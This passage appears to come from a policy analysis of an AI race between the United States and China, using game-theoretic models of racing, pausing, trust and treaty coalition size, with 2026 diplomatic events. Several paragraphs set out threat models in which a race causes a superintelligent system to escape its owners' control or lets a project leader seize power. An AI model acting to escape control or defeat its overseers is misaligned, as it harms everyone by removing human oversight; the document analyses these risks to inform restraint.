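Development takes years, and governments can watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, both start cautious, but if either accelerates, both race from then on.

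This can make caution stable even when *c* is only 1. If we ignore income from products sold before AGI arrives, two countries that stay cautious can expect 6 each. A country that cheats can expect 6.6 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but only 5 if AGI arrives later, when both are racing. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is above 62.5%. When we include income from products and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, both countries can stay cautious as long as mutual caution earns them more in the meantime than mutual racing.

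Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that arms control would be extremely unstable on the way to superintelligence if the race was close. In his view, a government worried enough about AI to sign a treaty would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He wanted the United States and its allies to build a lead large enough to give them time to make their systems safe.

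In terms of the RAND game, Aschenbrenner expects an enormous prize and very little time for a rival to react. If *A* rises from 10 to 30, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is above just 18%. His conclusion follows if both expectations are right, but it is weaker where cheating takes a long time or is easy to see. A government would struggle to hide a large new data centre for long, but it might be able to use a better training algorithm without leaving any evidence.

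His argument also assumes the danger stays fixed as the prize grows. A system powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance might also be harder to control, in which case *c* would rise along with *A*. Some models go further and treat catastrophe as outweighing anything a winner could gain. The large American lead he recommends is also what a Chinese government would fear most, so pursuing it could make the race closer and more dangerous.

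### What the American and Chinese governments say and do

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, when a reporter asked President Trump about slowing down, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

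That is the positional argument, but Trump had another reason for resisting limits. He said that people who warned about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". In the RAND game, a large gap between *A* and *B* favours racing, and so does a small *c*. A president who believes that the gap is large and *c* is small would probably go on resisting limits even if he stopped worrying about China.

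Xi came to Washington later that month. On the morning of their summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

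The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for handling serious incidents. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). None of these commitments required either country to slow AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

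On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries also expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. Six days later, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

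Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and a fourth was expected in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 20 November, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He was imprecise about the scope, referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions".

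China's official account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Its report, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, did not mention the military agreement that Bessent had described. On the public evidence, the two countries reached an understanding in Shenzhen about how armed forces may use AI, but set no limit on how capable either country's systems may become. The understanding is known mainly from the American side, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

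Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Prokerala. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust", and Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), fits that wording. If "globalist" is right, Trump was objecting specifically to international rules, which would include any treaty on AI restraint.

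Xi's words commit him to little, although these reports make China look like the more willing partner. Almost any government could endorse the goal of human control, and in these reports he proposed no cap on Chinese AI. He urged the APEC economies to use more of it. China has also criticised American export controls for holding back its companies. A country that is behind might favour common rules because it fears the technology or because rules would slow the country ahead, and Xi's statements fit either motive.

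The two governments agreed to talk, warn each other and keep humans in charge of weapons, none of which requires either to give up much strategic advantage. The positional view predicts this, but so does the theory of free riding, since states often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. American chip controls are better evidence that position matters. A government that saw AI purely as a shared danger might well try to slow down a rival's dangerous projects, but it would have the same reason to slow down its own. The United States has restricted China's access to chips while opposing limits on American development, which makes much more sense if it aims to stay ahead.

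### Security or primacy

A security dilemma, as Jervis used the term, arises between states that mainly want to be safe and would gladly stop arming if they could be sure the others had stopped too. Many people describe the AI race this way, but the term does not fit a contest for primacy, in which at least one state wants to be ahead for its own sake. Better information about a rival will not make that state stop, and may encourage it by revealing that the rival is weak.

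The RAND test uses only the difference between *A* and *B*, so it does not distinguish between these situations. One country might face payoffs of 10 for winning and 2 for losing because defeat would leave it at its rival's mercy. Another might face 18 and 10 because defeat would be comfortable and victory much better still. The gap is 8 in both cases, so the two countries would race under the same conditions. Better defences or a credible promise not to exploit a lead could raise the 2 and make the first country less afraid of losing, but they would do little for the second, which is already safe.

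Some public statements by leaders, such as "Whoever wins AI wins", sound like a bid for primacy. Others, such as Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence, sound like fear. The two motives are also hard to separate in principle, because a state that only wants to be safe may conclude that it has to dominate if attack has a large advantage over defence.

A state's response to an offer of equal limits, with inspections good enough to catch cheating in time, would reveal more about its aims than any speech. A state that mainly wanted safety and took the danger seriously would have good reason to accept, while one that wanted primacy would look for a reason to refuse. A refusal would mean less if the inspections were weak, because a frightened state would refuse too, or if the limits kept the refusing country behind. Fear would be a less plausible explanation if a leading country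 refused reliable limits that preserved its lead, though it might doubt that AI was dangerous. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported any such offer at Shenzhen.

A government's conduct between negotiations would also help show whether it wants security or primacy. A state that wanted security would probably spend heavily on protecting its own networks, share defensive tools that do little for an attacker, and take more care as its lead grew. A state that wanted primacy would use a growing lead to pull further ahead, and might resent even a close ally catching up. It would also be reluctant to give up chip controls, whatever it was offered in return, whereas a government that used them only for protection might trade them for limits it could verify. Records of private deliberations would be better evidence, but governments usually release them decades later, too late to help anyone drafting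 a treaty.

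## The view that shared danger makes restraint a problem of trust

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race because he thought superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous for everyone in it. Governments that understood this would rather hold back together, and each would race only if it expected the others to.

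### Why a bigger prize brings more danger

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who favour racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. It could do so only if it arrived too suddenly for rivals to catch up and could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival.

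On these assumptions, an American project could start a war. A nuclear-armed rival that was about to lose its deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the conflict small. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, which would be very hard on the scale required. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but only if the race was close, and then neither country could spare much time for safety. Better security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but that would give China more reason to attack.

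A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that a decisive military advantage makes it both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. It would also have to outclass every other AI system of its time, which probably means very fast progress and little time to work out how to control it.

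Even if a system obeyed its owners, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it could use it to seize power at home, because it would give them the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. A hurried, secret project would give the public and the legislature little chance to prevent this. The United States might therefore lose its democracy in a race meant to protect it from China.

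These dangers do not give every government the same reason to hold back. Loss of control threatens everyone, including rulers, but a leader who expected to command the system might see the extra power at home as a benefit. The risk to democracy also matters little to an undemocratic government, although China's rulers might worry that whoever ran the project could overthrow them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less certain about a preventive attack. Their three risks are being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially if officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A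 race could also lead to war less directly. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides in a crisis might believe they would win. Many of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, over which the two countries might fight anyway.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares only about survival decides to race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as human extinction. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk.

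An agreement with inspections could reverse this decision by cutting the chance of a Chinese project to, say, 5%. Counting more of the dangers could also reverse it. If war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home each had a 10% chance of ruining the project, it would have a 27% chance of failing, and a 20% chance of a Chinese project would be the smaller risk.

In Katzke and Futerman's view, the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, so inspectors would need only to reassure each side, and their methods "could be far from perfect". Inspecting superintelligence projects would also be easier than inspecting AI in general, because they would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a ban on such projects would not restrict ordinary military and civilian AI.

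This is the weakest part of their case, because companies may reach superintelligence through a long series of useful products, leaving no separate project to find. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

Talking is also more useful in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. Berkowitz reported that the White House said in September the new American and Chinese dialogue on "super intelligence" would meet by November. If both governments fear the technology, such meetings could make restraint more likely without imposing limits, because each side could learn that the other is afraid too.

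### Whether governments are informed and rational

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, arguing that an uninformed government would have no reason to race. But a government only needs to know about the prize to want to race. It can believe that the winner will dominate the world and still think that the dangers are imaginary. Such a government would race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

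President Trump comes close to this position. He dismissed the warnings in September but insisted on winning, and he also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A leader who believes that would see even a real danger as a reason to go faster.

Experts disagree as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at practically zero. In the paper's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, in which case good briefings could change a government's mind. But if the pattern arises because worried people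 are more likely to study the subject, briefings might change very little.

Governments also don't always act in their country's long-term interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that American presidents face an election every four years and may choose policies that help them stay in power but harm the country later. A leader could fully understand the danger and still prefer an economic boom before the next election.

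### A pause in numbers

Roussel and colleagues model the argument mathematically. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Whatever they choose, one of them eventually builds it. If that state raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. There is no such risk if it paused. The choice also depends on four other quantities.

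| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | How far the leader is ahead of the laggard |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | What a state loses by coming second when all goes safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | How bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty, *σ* | How much the result depends on luck |

(Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas somebody always builds it, so *σ* really works as a measure of luck.)

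A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. A state's expected payoff is therefore

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that its own system would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. It multiplies the state's odds by *e* raised to the power 0.15/*σ*, which is about 4.5 when *σ* is 0.1. If two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

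Now suppose that the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1.

| A state's choice | Its chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 50% | 0% |
| Races while its rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.26% |
| Pauses while its rival races | 18.2% | 12.26% |
| Races, and so does its rival | 42.5% | 15% |

If a state's rival pauses, racing raises the state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.26 points. Pausing is the better choice when *C*, the harm of catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is above 19.5 ÷ 12.26, or about 1.6.

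Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival is racing. It lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. A state should therefore pause alone only when *C* is above about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues call the situation below the lower threshold Preemption. It is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race although both would prefer a joint pause. They call the situation above the upper threshold Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. The situation between the thresholds is Trust, the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

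In the Trust range, the danger is great enough to hold a pause together but not great enough to make either state begin one alone. A joint pause and a race are both stable, so two governments with the same fears and the same technology could end up in either. How confident they have to be in each other depends on *C*. The payoffs above give these figures for *W* = 1:

| *C* | A state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above |
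|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 3% |

Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect is therefore reasonable when *C* is 6 but not when it is 2. Near the lower threshold, even a small suspicion would start a race.

### What winning is still worth

This model still includes the fear of falling behind, as did the RAND game, in which the danger had to exceed the expected gain from racing. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable when *C* is above about 0.8, and a state should pause alone when *C* is above about 5.9.

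For equally capable states with *σ* at 0.1, the two conditions simplify to

1 + *C* > 2.59*W* for a joint pause, and 1 + *C* > 9.86*W* for pausing alone.

The left-hand side is the drop in payoff from a safe win to a catastrophe, and *W* is the drop from a safe win to a safe loss. A joint pause is stable when the drop to catastrophe is at least about 2.6 times *W*. Halving *W* therefore helps as much as doubling the drop to catastrophe, and if losing safely were almost as good as winning safely, almost any danger would be enough to make a pause stable.

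The thresholds also depend on luck. If *σ* doubles to 0.2 while *W* is 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races while its rival pauses now has only a 68% chance of winning and so has less reason to take the risk.

*C* depends on values as well as forecasts. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind, so his *C* was enormous. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a *C* below zero, because it means that defeat is worse than death. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

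In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the government thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, so its *C* is zero when *W* is 1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that government would race even if its rival paused. The difference arises because the two papers are about different kinds of restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins after a pause, so a state that joins an equally matched rival in pausing has a 50% chance of ending up at that rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman are considering an agreement not to build superintelligence at all, which would leave neither country at the other's mercy.

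A government that wanted only to be safe would have little reason to break such a ban, but one that wanted primacy might. Suppose breaking the ban guaranteed that it would build superintelligence first, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If *C* is zero, breaking the ban has an expected value of 0.85, so the government would keep the ban only if it valued the world as it is at more than 85% of a safe win. If *C* is 2, that threshold falls to 55%.

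Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of *C* have been rising. They point to open letters signed by leading researchers, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and that year's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Most of this happened in 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office, and signing a declaration requires a government to give up far less than stopping a training run would. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, they infer from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing, and they do not claim that *C* has passed the threshold.

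### When the laggard exploits a pause

Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. American opponents of a pause often fear this. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused (a gap of 0.2, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1). If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. Racing adds 20 percentage points to the laggard's chance of a safe win and only 5.7 points to the chance of catastrophe, so it will race unless *C* is above about 3.6. The leader gains less from racing, so it prefers to pause once *C* is above about 1.35, even if the laggard races. When *C* is between about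 1.35 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing.

| *C* | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear lead can therefore help or hinder restraint. When *C* is 5, the lead removes the need for trust, because the leader will pause regardless and the laggard then prefers to pause too. When *C* is 2, the lead makes a joint pause impossible. Better communication would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

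The think tank's fear is reasonable in that case, but it does not justify racing. With *C* at 2, the leader's expected payoff is about 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. If it pauses, it still has a 62% chance of winning, and it avoids adding to the danger by rushing.

The leader could make cheating less attractive by promising to share the benefits. If that lowered *W* to 0.7, the laggard would stop exploiting the pause once *C* passed about 2.2. The leader could also start racing again if it caught the laggard cheating. The model leaves out this response because each state chooses only once, so it probably overstates what the laggard could gain when cheating is slow and easy to see.

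### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk mainly on surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The average was higher, between 14% and 19%, because some answers were very high. So 15% is close to the average but higher than the typical researcher's estimate.

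Not everyone trusts these answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions took the existential-risk point of view for granted. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about such disasters in four ways and received similar answers. That is good evidence that the exact wording made little difference, but all four questions were about disasters, and nobody knows what the people who refused would have said.

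A newer survey has more alarming results, but they concern smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They could count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A government might accept harm on that scale to win a race that it thought would decide who dominated the world.

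The researchers also estimated the total danger from AI, rather than the danger that racing *adds*, which is what matters when choosing between racing and pausing. The model assumes that a paused project is perfectly safe. If it still carried a 5% risk, and nothing else changed, the lower threshold for equal states with *W* at 1 would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

The result is even more sensitive to the risk from racing. If that risk were 5% instead of 15% and racing gave a state the same boost, a joint pause would be stable only when *C* was above about 6.8, and a state should pause alone only above about 32. Roussel and colleagues' own formulas give lower thresholds at 5%, 2.9 and 5.2, because they assume that a state taking less risk also gains less speed. The Trust range exists in all these versions, but no survey can show whether the United States and China are in it.

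### If the race has already begun

The trust argument holds only if a rival might still stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which neither state expects the other to stop. The first state to deploy artificial general intelligence bears a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, going first is worthwhile only if the prize is above 1,020. But if each state expects the other to deploy an equally risky system, waiting does not protect it from the catastrophe. The 1,000 then cancels out, and going first is worthwhile if the prize is above 20. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", which grows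 as the catastrophe gets worse.

The danger cancels out in the same way in the RAND game when the other country is already racing. Tan accepts that the RAND model may describe the choice before a race, but argues that a race is now under way and that each state should assume its rival will accelerate. So his disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is largely about whether either country can still expect the other to stop.

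Fear of a catastrophe can speed up a race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. It then believes that going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 100 to the state. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Here it exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if there were no prize. Both governments can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its system is safer.

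Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence yet. They don't see the secrecy or tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say most talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. They also cite the US government's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that even the United States has not raced consistently.

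If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American talk of winning an AI race could start one. A government in a trust dilemma has good reason to join a race when it hears its rival announce one. Rendall and colleagues therefore want Washington to avoid provoking Beijing and to share what it learns about safety. Sharing makes sense because no country gains when a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI. They give a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

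They are less confident that a ban would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Sharing safety research could also make a pause harder to keep. Take two equally capable states with *C* at 4 and *W* at 1. When racing carries a 15% risk, they can either sustain a joint pause worth 0.5 to each or race and get −0.175 each. If shared research cuts the risk to 5% without slowing anyone down, the pause is no longer stable, so the states race and get 0.275 each. That is much better than the more dangerous race but worse than the pause.

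## How positional cost changes the predicted size of a coalition

A treaty between two countries either includes both or doesn't exist, so two-country games cannot show how many states a lasting agreement needs. The ten-state example can, but it leaves out what a restrained state loses to rivals that race. Adding that loss makes every state more tempted to race, but it also makes the stable coalition larger.

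### Adding a stake to the ten-state example

As before, each state that restrains itself gives up *c* = 2.5 and provides a benefit of *b* = 1 to all *n* = 10 states. The new quantity is a stake, *d*, which is the position a state would lose if it showed restraint while all nine others raced. It loses *d*/(*n* − 1) to each racing rival, and the rival gains that amount. If *d* is 9, each restrainer loses 1 to each racer. Nobody gains or loses position when all ten states do the same thing. (The numbers are invented, and real states would fear some rivals more than others.)

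If *k* states show restraint, the payoffs are:

- for a state that restrains itself, *bk* − *c* − *d*(*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1)
- for a state that races, *bk* + *dk*/(*n* − 1)

A state that restrains itself gains its own benefit, *b*, and gives up *c*. It also starts losing position to every rival that races and stops taking position from every rival that doesn't. Those two groups include all nine of its rivals, so the change in position lowers its payoff by *d* in total. Its incentive to restrain itself is therefore *b* − *c* − *d*, however many others do the same. This equals −1.5 when *d* is 0 and −10.5 when *d* is 9.

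Members of a coalition decide together, so they compare joint restraint with a race in which everyone gets 0. A group of *k* gains from restraint only if

*bk* − *c* − *d*(*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1) ≥ 0.

With *d* at 9, three restrainers would each get 3 − 2.5 − 7 = −6.5, because each would lose 1 to each of the seven racers. Six would each get 6 − 2.5 − 4 = −0.5. Seven is the smallest coalition with a positive payoff, at 7 − 2.5 − 3 = 1.5 each.

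Seven is also the stable size. If one of the seven left, the other six would do better by racing, and the payoff of the state that left would drop from 1.5 to 0. A member of an eight-state coalition could raise its payoff from 3.5 to 14 by leaving, because the other seven would continue their restraint. These are the same tests of internal and external stability as before, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still describes them as the rules that determine a treaty's size.

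| Stake, *d* | Stable size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 1.5 | 14 | 52.5 |
| 27 | 9 | 3.5 | 36 | 67.5 |
| 63 | 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

Even a small stake enlarges the stable coalition. Its size rises to four once *d* passes about 0.64, a quarter of the effort cost, and to ten once *d* passes 58.5.

### Nearly every rival or none

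Positional cost makes racing more tempting, but it also makes the predicted coalition larger. Even when *d* is 0, every member is tempted to race and stays only because the coalition would collapse if it left. The stable size therefore depends on how many states it takes to make restraint worthwhile for the group. Positional cost raises that number because a small group loses position to many racing rivals, and a larger group has fewer of them.

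The coalition is larger because the stake rules out smaller ones, not because states like the treaty more. Without the stake, three keen states could start a treaty on their own. With *d* at 27, even eight states would rather race than restrain themselves while two rivals continue. Having no treaty also remains stable.

A treaty that needs more signatories is more likely to fail. Suppose that each of ten states has an independent one-in-five chance of refusing to sign, perhaps because of an election or a sceptical leader. A treaty that needs three of them will almost always succeed. One that needs seven will succeed 88% of the time, one that needs nine 38%, and one that needs all ten 11%.

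A nuclear treaty shows how a rival outside an agreement can undo it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, but Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, argues that the main US strategic concern was China. China had never joined the treaty and was building up such missiles, while the United States could not deploy its own in Asia. The Trump administration then pushed for an agreement among all three countries.

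### Why a large coalition need not mean small gains

Mathematically, the ten-state model with a stake is a special case of a model in Barrett's *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), reprinted in *Coalitions and Networks*, a collection from the Italian research institute FEEM. The stable size is again the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, rounded up. A stake adds *d*/(*n* − 1) to the benefit and *nd*/(*n* − 1) to the cost. When *d* is 9, the benefit becomes 2 and the cost becomes 12.5. The ratio is then 6.25, which again rounds up to seven members.

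Barrett concluded that a treaty could sustain full cooperation among all countries only if they had little to gain from it. He reached this result by considering a higher cost or a lower benefit, either of which makes full cooperation less valuable. A stake raises both, but the positional gains and losses cancel out across the ten states, so full restraint is worth 75 to them whatever the stake. The stable coalition achieves 22.5 of that without a stake and 52.5 when *d* is 9.

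If restraint were only a public good, near-universal membership in an AI treaty would be a sign that the treaty required little or achieved little. But if restraint also affects states' military and economic positions relative to one another, a treaty that nearly every state joins could be both demanding and valuable.

Caring about other countries has the opposite effect on coalition size. Kolstad found that when countries value one another's well-being, they cooperate under a wider range of conditions but form smaller stable coalitions. This makes sense because a country that counts benefits to others gets more value from each unit of effort, so it needs fewer partners to make the effort worthwhile.

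### The scramble to stay out

With *d* at 9, an outsider gets 14 and a member gets 1.5, so each state would much rather be one of the three outsiders. Barrett compares the decision to sign with a game of chicken. If states decide one after another, the first ones refuse, knowing that the rest will then have to sign to avoid a worse result. Here, the first three would stay out and the last seven would join. A government that expects a treaty therefore has a reason to commit early to racing.

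Any of the seven members could bring the coalition down by leaving, but an outsider could rescue it. If only six states were left, an outsider would get 1.5 by joining them and 0 if the six started to race. So a member might leave in the hope that an outsider would take its place.

When the stable size is ten, no state is left outside the agreement to replace one that leaves. Each state knows that leaving would end the agreement, which discourages leaving but also gives every state a veto. Full restraint is worth 7.5 to each state, so the other nine would together gain 67.5 if the last one joined. It could demand almost all of that in exchange for signing.

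Several states might try this at once. If two of them each publicly demanded 40, their demands would total 80, more than the 75 available. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models negotiators who can announce the minimum share they will accept, with some chance that the announcement will bind them. It shows how requiring everyone's consent can lead to wasteful delay. During such a delay over an AI treaty, all the states would keep racing.

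Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, and Barrett suggests interpreting the stable coalition size as that minimum. Such a clause would protect early signatories of an AI treaty, who would not have to stop until enough rivals had signed. It would not reduce what the last states to sign would give up by joining.

### Racing again in time

These results hold only if members start racing again when one of them leaves. The threat is credible in the model because six restrainers would get −0.5 each, so they would be better off racing. If they couldn't start racing again, a member would gain 10.5 by leaving and no coalition would last.

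A slow response can also make leaving a treaty worthwhile. Suppose a treaty covers ten years and *d* is 9. If one of the seven members left and the other six showed restraint for the whole decade, the state that left would get 12. It gets 1.5 by staying, so leaving is worthwhile if the others take more than an eighth of the decade, or 15 months, to respond. Without a stake, they could take up to 30 months before leaving became worthwhile. Even these limits may be too long, because they assume that a lead disappears once everyone is racing again.

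Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, similarly concludes that a pause between two countries lasts only while each has time to answer a secret advance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that being able to restart quickly makes it easier for a state to defect suddenly, but also reduces the advantage of defecting first. The exception is a technology that gives a state a decisive lead, or causes a catastrophe, before anyone can respond.

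A stake can make punishment more credible. In a repeated version of his game, reprinted by FEEM, Barrett considers a rule under which a cheater makes amends by cooperating for one round while everyone else defects. The threat is credible only if the others prefer this to forgiving the cheater immediately. In the ten-state example, each of them gets 7.5 per round from forgiving but only 1 from punishing without a stake, so they would forgive. With a stake, each punisher also takes *d*/9 from the cheater, and punishing is better once *d* passes 58.5, the same figure at which the stable size reached ten.

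### Looking further ahead

Larger coalitions can survive without a stake if states foresee that one departure would set off others, as in Harstad's example. A member of a six-state coalition gets a payoff of 3.5. If it left, others would follow until three members remained, and it would get only 3 as an outsider, so it stays. A nine-state coalition holds for the same reason.

Foresight does not help when *d* is 9. A state that leaves a coalition of more than seven can expect the coalition to shrink to seven, which would give the state 14 as an outsider, far more than the 7.5 it could get from full restraint. With foresight, up to nine states can cooperate without a stake, but only seven can when *d* is 9. A large enough stake raises the minimum size of a workable coalition and can also lower the maximum.

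Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, also let the remaining states form coalitions of their own. In their pollution example, which has no positional stake, all the regions cooperate if there are two, three or five of them, but not if there are four. With four regions, one can stay out, knowing that the other three will cooperate, and get a payoff of 9.5 instead of the 8 it would get if all four cooperated. With five, the other four would split into a group of three and a single region, so staying out would bring only 10.5, compared with 12.5 from full cooperation.

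The exact numbers depend on the assumptions about costs, but the example shows that each additional state does not necessarily make a treaty steadily harder. The difficulty depends on what the other states would do if one left.

### If one racing state is enough

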